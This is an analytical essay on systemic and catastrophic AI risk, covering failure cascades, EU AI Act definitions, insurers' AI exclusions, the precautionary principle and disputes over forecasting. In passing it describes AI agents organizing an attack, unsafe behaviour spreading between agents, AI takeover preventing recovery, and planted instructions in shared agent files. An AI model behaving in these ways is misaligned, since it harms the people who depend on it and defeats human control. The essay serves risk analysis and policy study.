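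People might survive a permanent loss of human control, and even prosper, without being able to change the direction of their civilization. Historical death tolls contain no information about that kind of loss.

### Reasons for caution

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. If hospitals and power companies take years to adopt AI, they have time to notice failures and keep older systems as backups. Slow adoption also reduces the number of connections through which failures can spread.

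This is a good argument against assuming that a more capable model immediately makes society more fragile. It applies less well to harms that spread among systems already in use. OpenAI's agents organized a large attack within days, without waiting for any industry to reorganize. Slow organizations can also be slow to make repairs, as the users of unpatched servers were in 2003.

AI may also help defenders find and fix problems faster. If it speeds up the outbreak and the whole response equally, the final damage stays the same, but part of the response may not speed up. Suppose an outbreak doubles every 12 hours, and stopping it takes 24 hours of technical work plus 12 hours for managers to approve the fix. The outbreak grows eightfold. If the outbreak and the technical work both become ten times faster while approval still takes 12 hours, the outbreak grows 4,096-fold.

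Automatic limits avoid this delay. The five-second pause during the flash crash of 2010 worked because nobody had to approve it at the time. The argument from faster repair is therefore strong only where operators have agreed in advance what a machine may stop, because otherwise a fix has to wait for people. Defenders also gain more from AI that finds faults before an outbreak starts, when they don't yet have to outpace its spread.

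Sienicki and Sienicki consider the objection that institutions will adapt, as they did to aviation and nuclear energy. They accept that the historical record is a substantial reason to doubt predictions of catastrophe. However, the record shows only that institutions can learn. They may not learn in time, and may fall behind even while improving. Aviation safety investigators can also learn from each crash, whereas an irreversible loss would leave nobody to apply the lesson.

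The lack of a loss record is a problem for both sides. Grey and Segerie note that the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, but most involve limited harms such as car crashes and biased decisions. Small AI incidents may be as poor a guide to the largest ones as small epidemics are to the deadliest, and incidents involving older chatbots may not resemble those involving newer agents.

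*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with new medicines. When a drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what that damage looks like and need to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong, so they have no complete set of events to assign probabilities to.

Nobody can calculate a tail exponent for AI, as researchers have tried to do for epidemics and wars. This weakens both the claim to know that AI has a fat tail and the argument that the absence of a disaster is evidence of a thin one. The case for putting AI in the same class of risk has to rely on mechanisms, some of which researchers have tested.

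Kolt and colleagues argue that the classification matters because the harm from waiting can multiply, while the losses from acting early are often additive. A safety requirement that turns out to be unnecessary wastes a certain amount of money, whereas a cascade keeps growing. But losses from early action can multiply too. If a rule delayed AI tools that speed up medical research, it would delay both the first discoveries and the later ones that built on them. The argument is convincing for modest measures such as extra safeguards or a brief delay, but less so for a long halt to development.

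### What would have to fail

In their failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) ask what would have to go wrong for AI to cause a civilization-scale disaster. A first failure has to spread through services that depend on one another. Later failures may hinder the response to earlier ones, for instance when a communications failure delays repair engineers. People may also lose the ability to coordinate, even if they still have the necessary equipment and knowledge.

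Several barriers can interrupt this sequence. For a system that pursues the wrong goals, they are technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and finally recovery. Some of these barriers may not prevent other kinds of disaster. For example, alignment would not stop a terrorist who uses an obedient model.

If the six barriers each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all six fail together once in a million cases. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming independence, because barriers may rely on the same models, information or communications. Suppose that in 1% of cases a shared weakness raises every barrier's chance of failure to 90%, while each barrier still fails 10% of the time overall. All six then fail together about once in 190 cases, and adding a seventh barrier with the same weakness would hardly help.

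Even a disaster on this scale need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki write the total risk of a permanent loss *E* as

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

where *C* is a civilization-scale catastrophe caused with the help of AI and *Q* is the chance of avoiding permanent loss if that catastrophe happens. If *P*(*C*) is 2% and *Q* is 95%, the first term is 0.1%. The last term covers permanent losses without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual transfer of decisions to AI that people can no longer reverse.

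The chance of recovering from a catastrophe, *Q*, can fall even when the risk of permanent loss also falls. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe and two of those 20 end in permanent loss, so *Q* is 90%. A safeguard then prevents 15 of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones. Four catastrophes remain, one of them permanent, so *Q* falls to 75% even though the chance of permanent loss has halved.

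The analysis gives no probabilities for any of these steps. It is mainly useful for showing how much evidence each claim needs. Experiments can support the claim that failures spread between AI systems, but a claim of extinction must also explain why people in every part of the world would fail to survive or adapt. Unlike an ordinary cascade, a takeover by a hostile or indifferent system could explain this, because the system might keep preventing recovery.

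### The European definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

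Kolt and colleagues criticize the definition for largely ignoring cascades, but they quote it without its phrase about propagation across the value chain. Their criticism is too strong when applied to the full definition, though it is partly right about the definition's effect. The value chain runs from a model's developer to the companies that build products on the model, and then to their customers. A flaw that travels down this chain is a common-cause failure. The phrase does not clearly cover an instruction that passes from one company's agent to another's.

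Hacker, Kasirzadeh and colleagues describe the AI Act's idea of spread as vertical, in contrast to the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers horizontal spread among users of large online platforms. They list interactions between multiple agents among the risks that neither law addresses. Financial regulators have had a more suitable model for years. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz defined systemic risk in finance as the probability that one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

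Other parts of the European rules come closer. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions models that copy themselves and events that could start "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" on an entire city, field of activity or community. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

The code of practice also lists characteristics that can contribute to systemic risk, including, according to Hacker and colleagues, high speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal. These three correspond closely to three of the five tests. Developers must consider the listed characteristics only for risks that already meet the basic definition. The code also names four specific risks to assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Because it names loss of control, it covers a single system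 seizing control more directly than it covers an outbreak among ordinary agents.

The focus on the most advanced models creates another gap. Hacker and colleagues point out that a model could stop counting as systemically risky when more capable ones appear, even if just as many people still depend on it. The most advanced models also may not be the main concern when unsafe behaviour spreads between agents. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, more capable models were often more resistant, so a large population of cheap, older agents could be easier to infect.

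## Deciding and insuring when past losses are a poor guide

Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and they count on only a few customers having a bad year at the same time. This works well for common accidents such as falls from ladders. But insurers have almost no record of losses from widely used AI models, and one fault in such a model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

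### Why selling more policies may not help

Suppose an insurer covers *n* equal risks, each with variance *v*, and every pair of losses has correlation *r*. The variance of the average loss is

$$v\left[\frac{1-r}{n} + r\right]$$

When *r* is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the insurer sells more policies, but when *r* is 0.05, it never falls below 5% of *v*, so an insurer with a million such policies is no better diversified than one with 20 independent policies.

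Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, so the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about $10 million, and $130 million covers almost every year. If the correlation between any two firms' losses is 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about $223 million.

That correlation could come from a fault in a shared model that makes all 10,000 firms claim together once in 2,000 years, while their other losses stay independent. The fault accounts for only $5 million of the expected $100 million a year, and twenty years of claims would have a 99% chance of containing no sign of it. But the insurer needs $10 billion available to pay the claims if it happens. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost is $500 million a year, and each firm's premium rises from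 about $10,000 to about $60,000. Few firms would pay six times their expected loss, and an insurer that excludes the shared fault can keep charging about $10,000.

### How insurers have treated AI

Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, yet AI is not among the top 20 categories in insurance claims data, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). Allianz says this is because insurers file many AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability, and most cannot yet track AI's part in them. Allianz sells insurance, so it benefits if businesses believe that hidden losses are large. Still, insurers cannot conclude that AI losses are rare from records that leave out AI's role.

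In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard forms behind most American business insurance, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. The form's definition of generative AI includes any model trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code.

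The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion, for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a claimant's unproven allegation could be enough to trigger it. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

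An insurer that files for an AI exclusion gains the option to use it but may never do so. AIG filed for one but has no current plans to apply it. A Verisk vice-president who helped write the standard forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Researchers at RAND had no figures either. They found that the largest group of insurers neither covers nor excludes AI explicitly, as Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. There is therefore much stronger evidence that insurers are preparing to withdraw coverage than that they have done so.

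Under a silent policy, customers may find out only after a loss whether they are covered. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad AI exclusions could also be confusing (Saini, 2026).

A few insurers cover AI explicitly. Munich Re pays if a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Two specialist insurers also offer cover, Armilla up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. These limits are small compared with the largest losses. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

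Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. They judged that false statements by a model and a gradual decline in its accuracy meet all the usual conditions for insurance. A failure of a model that many companies share does not, because the losses are not independent, have no clear upper limit and would cost more to insure than customers would pay. They found no public product that covers the combined losses of many companies from such a failure.

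The broad exclusions therefore remove coverage for many risks that insurers could pool, as well as for the one they cannot. But Leung and colleagues may be too optimistic in treating false statements as independent. If thousands of companies use the same model, an update that makes it worse at a common task could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

### Who could pay for the largest losses

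Large cyberattacks pose the same problem, and insurers have had longer to work on it. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Private insurers therefore still cover ordinary cyber losses but no longer cover some of the most extreme ones.

Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* warns that cyber losses could exceed the insurance limits companies chose based on past losses, and suggests that some companies may need to double their limits. Higher limits help a company whose own loss is large, but they also increase what insurers owe if many companies claim together. In a separate study with the London School of Economics, Swiss Re concluded that extreme accumulations of cyber losses exceed what private insurers can carry. It proposes dividing these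 losses between insurers, investors and governments (Hinton, 2026, in *Swiss Re*). Swiss Re would benefit if governments took the most dangerous layer, but holding $10 billion for a rare event does have a real cost.

Governments have covered such a layer of losses before. The United States has backed insurance for nuclear power plants since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002, and Britain helped set up a terrorism insurance pool in 1993 after bombings in London. CSIS favours a similar scheme for AI but notes that, while the locations of nuclear plants are known, a fault in an AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses with no common regulator.

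Catastrophe bonds would let investors take the risk instead, losing their money if a specified event occurs, such as an earthquake above a certain strength. Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has agreed on an equivalent measure for AI. An hour-long outage might cost customers almost nothing, while a subtle error that causes no outage might cost them billions.

Better data would make all these schemes easier to price. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. However much money is available, insurance cannot cover a loss such as human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim or to pay.

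### The precautionary principle

*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Taleb, Read and colleagues, argues that if an action might cause severe harm to health or the environment worldwide, people should not take it unless its supporters can show with near-certainty that it is safe. The paper reserves this rule for risks of systemic ruin and accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis for other harms.

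Their argument starts from repetition. A 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but anyone who accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 independent risks of this size, the chance of ruin is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

and it approaches 100% as the number of risks grows. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

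The arithmetic is a good reason to judge a policy by all the risks it allows rather than one at a time. But ruin is certain only if the risks do not shrink fast enough. If the *n*th risk is 1/(*n* + 1)², the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the chance of surviving *N* of them is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\right)=\frac{N+2}{2(N+1)}$$

This chance of survival never falls below one half, although the first risk is 2,500 times larger than 1 in 10,000. Risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that the chance of surviving the first *N* of them is only 1/(*N* + 1). For independent risks that are each below 100%, long-run survival is possible if and only if the sum of all the risks is finite.

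A technology's risk might fall quickly enough to avoid certain ruin if its developer learns from each generation, or it might rise if each generation is more powerful. The repetition argument cannot settle which is happening, and it does not account for timing. The average wait for ruin is 10,000 years at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and a million years at 1 in a million. Ruin is eventually certain in both cases, but most people would strongly prefer the longer wait.

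Taleb, Read and colleagues also argue that uncertainty calls for more caution. Suppose damage follows a bell curve with an average of 10 units, and ruin occurs at 40. If the standard deviation is 10, the chance of ruin is 0.13%. If analysts are less sure and the standard deviation is 15, the chance rises to 2.3%. Doubts about a climate model, for example, are therefore a poor reason to be less cautious. This argument is sound whenever the best guess is safely below the point of ruin, and it does not assume that harm is infinite or ruin is certain.

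### When every option carries some risk

*The Precautionary Principle* treats harm that lasts forever as infinite. Any chance of ruin, however small, then carries infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But this makes a 1-in-100 chance of ruin as bad as a 1-in-a-billion chance. If every option, including doing nothing, has some risk of ruin, the method cannot rank them.

Always choosing the option with the lowest chance of ruin would restore a ranking, but a government would then have to accept millions of ordinary deaths to reduce the chance of extinction from two in a billion to one in a billion. Treating ruin as a large but finite loss avoids this. If extinction counts as 8.2 billion deaths, that reduction saves about eight lives on average. Counting future generations would raise the number, perhaps enormously, but a government could still compare it with other losses.

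Taleb, Read and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This is a good reason not to worry about ordinary events such as scratching one's nose, but it is little evidence that a new technology is safe. The record is also weaker evidence of safety than its length suggests, because if life had ended, nobody would be here to observe it. And if ruin is infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, so someone still has to decide which probabilities to ignore.

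The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, because regulation carries risks too. Taleb, Read and colleagues answer that most risks, such as crossing the road, are local and fall outside their version of the principle. They welcome experiments whose failures stay small, since people can learn from those failures. Their answer covers most everyday cases, but not a choice between two systemic risks. For example, banning a powerful AI system might prevent an AI takeover but delay a pandemic vaccine.

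They recognize that precaution can cause systemic harm, and they advise removing the source of a threat, or putting barriers in its way, rather than adding an intervention with effects of its own. This is a sensible default because a new intervention can fail in unfamiliar ways, but removing something people depend on can also do great harm. For example, cutting trade to stop a crop disease could cause a famine in countries that import their food.

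Taleb, Read and colleagues use genetically modified crops as their main example. They argue that such crops can spread and breed with wild plants, and that farmers grow the same varieties over vast areas. They exempt small-scale nuclear power because its accidents are local. In 2016, a review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that food from genetically modified crops was less safe than other food. Taleb and his colleagues would reply that a few decades without disaster prove little. They are right about the statistics, since thirty years without a disaster are compatible with a yearly risk of almost 10%. But spread alone does not lead to ruin, and they do not explain how a crop failure would become permanent and worldwide.

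They reject the argument that genetically modified crops could prevent hunger, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison is fair only if the crops carry a real chance of ruin, which is the point in dispute.

### The exchange over COVID-19 forecasts

On 17 March 2020, John Ioannidis warned in the medical news outlet *Stat* that governments were making decisions about COVID-19 without reliable data. He wrote that nobody yet knew how deadly the disease was, and that lockdowns might do more harm than the disease itself. In one of his scenarios, the virus infected 1% of Americans and killed about 10,000, a death toll the United States passed three weeks later.

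In June, Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner published *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions and models very sensitive to small changes, and pointed to forecasts that had greatly overestimated how many hospital beds New York would need.

Taleb and colleagues agree that the forecasts were bad but reject better forecasting as the answer. In a fat-tailed distribution, the average of past events settles extremely slowly. With an α of about 1.13, they calculate, it takes 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the mean as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell curve. They recommend studying the tail instead. They also observe, correctly, that a forecast can prompt people to prevent the outcome it predicted. But forecasters can use this to excuse any failed forecast unless they state in advance what will happen if people do not act.

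Ioannidis and colleagues also called the list of 72 epidemics a biased selection, because tens of millions of outbreaks with only a couple of deaths must have occurred. Taleb and colleagues replied that a study of extremes leaves out small events on purpose. They are right about the shape of the tail, but the small outbreaks matter for deciding how to react to a new one. If there have been 20 million outbreaks and 72 killed more than 1,000 people, a random new outbreak has about a 1 in 280,000 chance of doing so.

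By late January 2020, COVID-19 was spreading quickly between people in a large city, so it was no longer a random new outbreak. The two sides were therefore answering different questions. The tail shows how bad an epidemic may be once it is large, while evidence about transmission shows how likely it is to become large. Estimates of how many deaths slightly earlier action would have prevented support Taleb's side on timing. They do not show that every later restriction did more good than harm, which was another of Ioannidis's concerns.

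Taleb's position softened during the exchange. In his first statement, in June, Taleb (2020) wrote that any source of uncertainty should lead people to take "the most paranoid route". The August version, written with Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo, added "under some conditions" and limited the argument to systemic harms that multiply. The revision is an improvement, because uncertainty about the side effects of a drastic response is also a reason for caution in using it.

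### The dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues support their case with the "dismal theorem", which the economist Martin Weitzman published in 2009 in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Weitzman began by noting that we can never learn exactly how widely outcomes vary from limited data. A forecast that allows for this uncertainty has a fat tail even if the process itself follows a bell curve. Economists also usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. Together, the fat tail and this assumption can make the expected benefit of protecting the future infinite.

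Suppose, as a simplified example, that the chance of future consumption falling below a fraction *c* of today's level is *c*², so a 90% loss has a chance of 1 in 100 and a 99% loss a chance of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/*c*³ times as much to people left with the fraction *c*. Each further tenfold fall is then 100 times less likely but makes the extra unit 1,000 times more valuable. The rarest outcomes dominate, as they do on the ladder of nuclear escalation, so the expected value of a guaranteed extra unit in the future is infinite.

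If consumption cannot fall below some floor *f*, the expected value is finite and equals 3/*f* − 2. The answer therefore depends on *f*, and nobody knows the right value for it. If the floor is 1% of today's consumption, people today should be willing to give up 298 units to guarantee one extra unit in the future, and if it is 0.1%, they should be willing to give up 2,998.

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result needs special assumptions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay any amount to avoid an infinitesimal chance of total loss, which no real society does. Nordhaus also argued that people can learn about climate change and adjust their policies before the worst happens.

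Nordhaus showed that Weitzman's theorem is not a general objection to cost-benefit analysis. Taleb and colleagues therefore go too far in citing it to show that weighing trade-offs is an error when existence is at stake. Weitzman concluded more mildly that cost-benefit estimates for catastrophes depend heavily on assumptions about the tail, and that economists should admit this. Nordhaus's reply does not refute that conclusion, because a finite estimate is not much use if an arbitrary choice can increase it tenfold. Learning also helps less with a harm that doubles every few days than with one that develops over decades.

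### Responding to a small and poorly understood harm

Suppose officials find ten cases of a new disease, cases double every four days, and contact tracers can contain up to 100. The outbreak will pass that limit in about 13 days. Officials can wait three days for a laboratory test, because there will be only about 17 cases by then. A study of the death rate that takes three weeks would come too late, when there are already about 380 cases. Ioannidis's advice to collect data first therefore works for the test but not for the study. Undetected cases would leave less time for either.

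Suppose containment costs $100 million, an uncontrolled epidemic would cost $100 billion, and only one alarm in 100 is real. Officials who respond to 100 alarms spend $10 billion, nearly all of it on false alarms, and avoid a loss of $100 billion. Acting early is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each response cost $5 billion, more than one alarm in 20 would have to be real.

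False alarms can also do direct harm. In 1976, after a new swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the United States vaccinated about 45 million people. The expected pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. Some experts had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the virus spread, which would have avoided most of the harm while keeping most of the protection.

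Officials can learn the rate of false alarms from experience, even if they cannot learn the average loss from a missed epidemic. Taleb and colleagues argue that ordinary estimates of how often an alarm system is right can mislead when losses have very fat tails. But an alarm is either false or not, and they accept elsewhere that yes-or-no outcomes are much easier to forecast than the size of losses.

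The approaches give different advice about the ten cases.

| Approach | What to do now | How to count false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Cover ordinary losses, and limit or share the cost of an event that hits everyone | As lost business, if exclusions are too broad |
| *The Precautionary Principle* | Stop the source if ruin is plausible, and otherwise weigh costs and benefits | Ignore them if ruin is plausible |
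| Taleb and colleagues | Act at once with cheap measures that slow the spread, such as quarantine for travellers and limits on large gatherings | Accept many, if each is cheap |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Collect better data, and count the harm from the response | As a full cost |
| Cost-benefit analysis with a finite worst loss | Compare the cost of acting with the expected loss, under several assumptions about the tail | Multiply their cost by their frequency |

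For most small outbreaks, the cost-benefit approach and the approach of Taleb and colleagues lead to the same first step, because cheap early measures need only a small chance of success to be worthwhile. The approaches diverge when the measures become expensive. The size of the tail, the chance that the alarm is real and the harm from the response then all matter, and a rule based on only one of them can lead to a very bad decision.

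The same reasoning applies to a suspicious instruction in files that AI agents share. A company can usually freeze the files and stop the agents for an hour, then restart them if the instruction proves harmless. If a hospital relies on such agents to check drug doses, stopping them could injure patients, so the hospital needs another way to check doses already in place.
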